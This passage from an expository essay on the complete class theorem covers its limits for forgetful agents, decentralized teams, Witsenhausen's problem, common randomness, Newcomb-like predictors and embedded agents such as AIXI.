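If the payoffs vary smoothly with the policy's probabilities, a weaker result holds without convexity. For every admissible policy, there is a prior under which no small change in the policy raises the average payoff to first order.

Each direction in which the policy could change gives a list of the rates at which the payoffs in each environment would change. These lists form a convex set, even if the payoffs themselves do not. If every rate in some list were positive, a small step in that direction would dominate the policy, so an admissible policy has no such list. A hyperplane therefore separates the set from all lists with only positive rates, and the hyperplane's normal vector gives the prior.

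For the forgetful agent, this prior gives environment 1 probability 1 − p. The condition can be very weak, because it only means that the agent cannot gain by changing its choice on one occasion while keeping its policy for the other. For example, the policy p = 1/2 meets the condition under an even prior, yet it has the lowest average payoff of all the agent's policies under that prior.

### Several controllers

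The theorem fails in the two-action example even if the agent is not absent-minded and only forgets what it did before. Such an agent knows which occasion it is, so it can choose a with probability p on the first occasion and q on the second, for payoffs of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). Setting both probabilities to 1/2 still gives (1/4, 1/4), which no policy of this kind dominates because √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) is never above 1.

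Two controllers at different sites who cannot communicate face the same problem. Isbell interpreted a forgetful decision maker as an organisation of many agents with the same interests, which control theorists call a *team*. In *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, Yüksel and Saldi (2016) study the joint probability distributions over observations and actions that a team's policies can produce. In general, these distributions do not form a convex set. The exceptions include problems where each controller knows everything that earlier controllers knew, just as a single agent with full memory knows everything it knew before.

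A team policy is *person-by-person optimal* if no controller can raise the expected payoff by changing only its own part. In a finite problem, the local version of the theorem implies that every admissible team policy is person-by-person optimal for some prior, because the payoffs are linear in each controller's own probabilities. But the team may do better if several controllers change together. For example, with an even prior, p = q = 1/2 is person-by-person optimal and has an expected payoff of 1/4, but the team gets 1/2 if both controllers always take action a.

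### Witsenhausen's problem

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a control problem with only two controllers and two actions that is still unsolved. The initial state x₀ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds an input u₁, which changes the state to x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second controller sees x₁ with added normal noise of variance 1 and chooses u₂. The team's loss is k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)², so u₁ is penalized for its size, but u₂ is penalized only for its distance from x₁.

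If a single controller with full memory made both choices, this would be an ordinary LQG problem and a linear policy would be optimal. In the standard test case, k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller does nothing, the loss is 0.962, all from the second controller's error. If the first controller cancels x₀ completely, the loss is 1, all from its input. The best linear policies have a loss of 0.96.

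Witsenhausen's nonlinear policy moves the state to 5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller can almost always distinguish these two values despite the noise, so its error adds almost nothing to the cost. The first controller's input adds 0.404, which is nearly the whole cost. This input both changes the state and gives the second controller information about it.

Later policies use more levels, so that the first controller does not have to move the state as far. *Deterministic Annealing Optimization for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Stochastic Control Problems* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2016) reports a cost of 0.166923 for a staircase of five slightly sloping steps on each side of zero. *A local search algorithm for the Witsenhausen's counterexample* (Tseng and Tang, 2017) improved on all earlier results. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control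 Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng) presents a faster program that gave 0.166897, with controllers very close to the best known. The lowest known cost is about 0.1669, roughly one-sixth of the best linear cost.

Nobody has proved that this is close to the minimum. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) notes that the best known cost is 12.5 times a proven lower bound. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, claim to have found exactly when linear policies are optimal. By their formula, linear policies are optimal for every k if σ is at most 1/2, but if σ = 5 they are optimal only when k is at least about 1.98. They also claim that below this boundary no staircase with finitely many polynomial steps is optimal, although such staircases can come arbitrarily close to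 optimal. Their proof needs independent checking because it is in a recent preprint and they acknowledge using AI tools to expand their arguments into detailed derivations.

Witsenhausen's problem is consistent with the complete class theorem. The distribution of x₀ is known, so there is only one environment, and an optimal policy is Bayes-optimal. But a designer cannot find such a policy in the usual way, by designing the estimator and the control law separately, because the second controller's best estimate of x₁ depends on the first controller's policy, just as the driver's belief depended on the driver's own policy.

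### What a shared random number restores

Suppose the members of a team share a random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independent of the environment. They can all use u to pick the same one of two team policies, so the risk set is convex. They don't have to communicate while they act, because each can carry a copy of the same list of random numbers. For example, if the standard deviation in Witsenhausen's problem is either 1 or 5, every admissible policy for a team with this *common randomness* is Bayes-optimal for some prior over the two values.

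Common randomness does not reduce the expected cost when the prior is known. Yüksel and Saldi show that deterministic team policies are optimal for a given expected cost, so common randomness cannot improve on the best policies in Witsenhausen's original problem. It also gives the second controller no information about x₀.

Common randomness also cannot produce every pattern of joint behaviour in which no controller's action depends on information it lacks. *Common randomness and distributed control* (Anantharam and Borkar, 2007) gives a counterexample. *Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs* (Anantharam, 2025) shows that controllers that share entangled particles can achieve strictly higher reward than controllers with common randomness.

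Anantharam's example uses the *Mermin–Peres square*. One agent is told a row of a 3 × 3 grid and the other a column, both chosen at random. Each fills in its three cells with 1 or −1. The row must multiply to 1 and the column to −1, and the agents must agree on the cell they share. No single grid works, because the product of all nine cells would be 1 when computed by rows and −1 when computed by columns. Agents with common randomness therefore succeed at most eight times in nine, while agents who measure entangled particles can always succeed. A policy that is admissible among those with common randomness can thus be dominated by a policy from a larger class.

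### Environments that respond to the policy

In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains 1. A reliable predictor has already examined the agent's policy and put 10 in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open box.

If the two environments are "closed box full" and "closed box empty", taking both boxes dominates taking only the closed box. It yields 11 instead of 10 if the closed box is full, and 1 instead of 0 if it is empty. But an agent whose policy is to take both finds the closed box empty and gets 1, while an agent whose policy is to take only the closed box gets 10. The contents are fixed before the agent acts, but they depend on its policy. A prior over "full" and "empty" cannot represent this, because it gives both policies the same chance of finding the box full. Many philosophers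 still recommend taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is inside, but taking only the closed box is better for a designer who sets the policy before the predictor examines it.

The designer can fix the comparison by treating the predictor's whole rule for responding to policies as the environment. The two policies then have payoffs of 1 and 10 in a single environment, and dominance ranks them correctly.

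The risk of a mixture may still differ from the mixture of the risks. Suppose a predictor runs a copy of the agent's policy, and the copy randomizes independently of the agent. In environment 1, the agent gets 1 if it and the copy both choose a. In environment 2, it gets 1 if both choose b. An agent that chooses a with probability p has expected payoffs of p² and (1 − p)², the same as the forgetful agent, although it acts only once and forgets nothing. Setting p = 1/2 gives (1/4, 1/4), while the average of the payoffs for "always a" and "always b" is (1/2, 1/2). So p = 1/2 is again admissible but not Bayes-optimal for any prior.

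If the agent can toss its coin and commit to the result before the predictor makes the copy, the copy takes the same action. The agent can then reach every mixture, and the theorem applies. If the predictor makes the copy first, only the local version holds. With some predictors, though, mixing policies still averages their payoffs. For example, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a copy with its own coins, an agent that leaves the open box with probability p gets 10p + (1 − p), which is linear in p.

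In the comments on his essay, Demski discusses the researcher Scott Garrabrant's more general objection that dominance arguments do not apply once one correctly accounts for what the agent controls. Demski is not sure that the objection makes sense, but he considers it an open question whether the theorem makes sense when an agent reasons about statements that refer to itself.

He also mentions bargaining as a possible reason not to accept every improvement. Suppose one person proposes how to divide $10 and the other can accept or refuse. If the other refuses, both get nothing, so accepting any offer above zero is better than refusing it. But if the proposer knows the other's policy, someone who accepts everything will be offered one cent, and someone who refuses anything below $5 will be offered $5. As in Newcomb's problem, comparing actions for a fixed offer leaves out the policy's effect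 on the offer.

### Agents that are part of their environment

AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for all computable environments, assumes that nothing in the environment can alter its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its prior, so the prior leaves out the true environment if that environment contains another agent running AIXI.

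Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, a variant of AIXI that assumes the same laws produce its actions and its observations. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to hypotheses under which that action is more likely. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, the agent takes action a 90% of the time and action b otherwise, and the reward is 1 whichever it takes. Under the second, the agent takes a 10% of the time and b otherwise, and the reward is always 0. Joint AIXI expects a reward of 0.9 from a and 0.1 from b, although the action doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. If taking a also reduces the reward by 0.1, b dominates a, but joint AIXI still prefers a. Its weights on the hypotheses change with the action, whereas the prior in the complete class theorem is the same for every policy.

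Joint AIXI can also fail to learn. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's last action as its reward. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the rewards it receives goes to zero. Under AIXI's own prior, this probability never falls below a fixed positive level. But an adversary chooses the actions in this proof, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. They also show that joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes, if it rescales its predictions so that the probabilities add up to one.

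Wyeth and Hutter consider *reflective oracles* a better solution. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable output of programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it randomises where a definite answer would contradict itself. A version of AIXI with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its prior can include environments that contain agents like itself. This agent is Bayes-optimal for that prior by construction, but this does not imply that every undominated policy in such environments is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves its own program.
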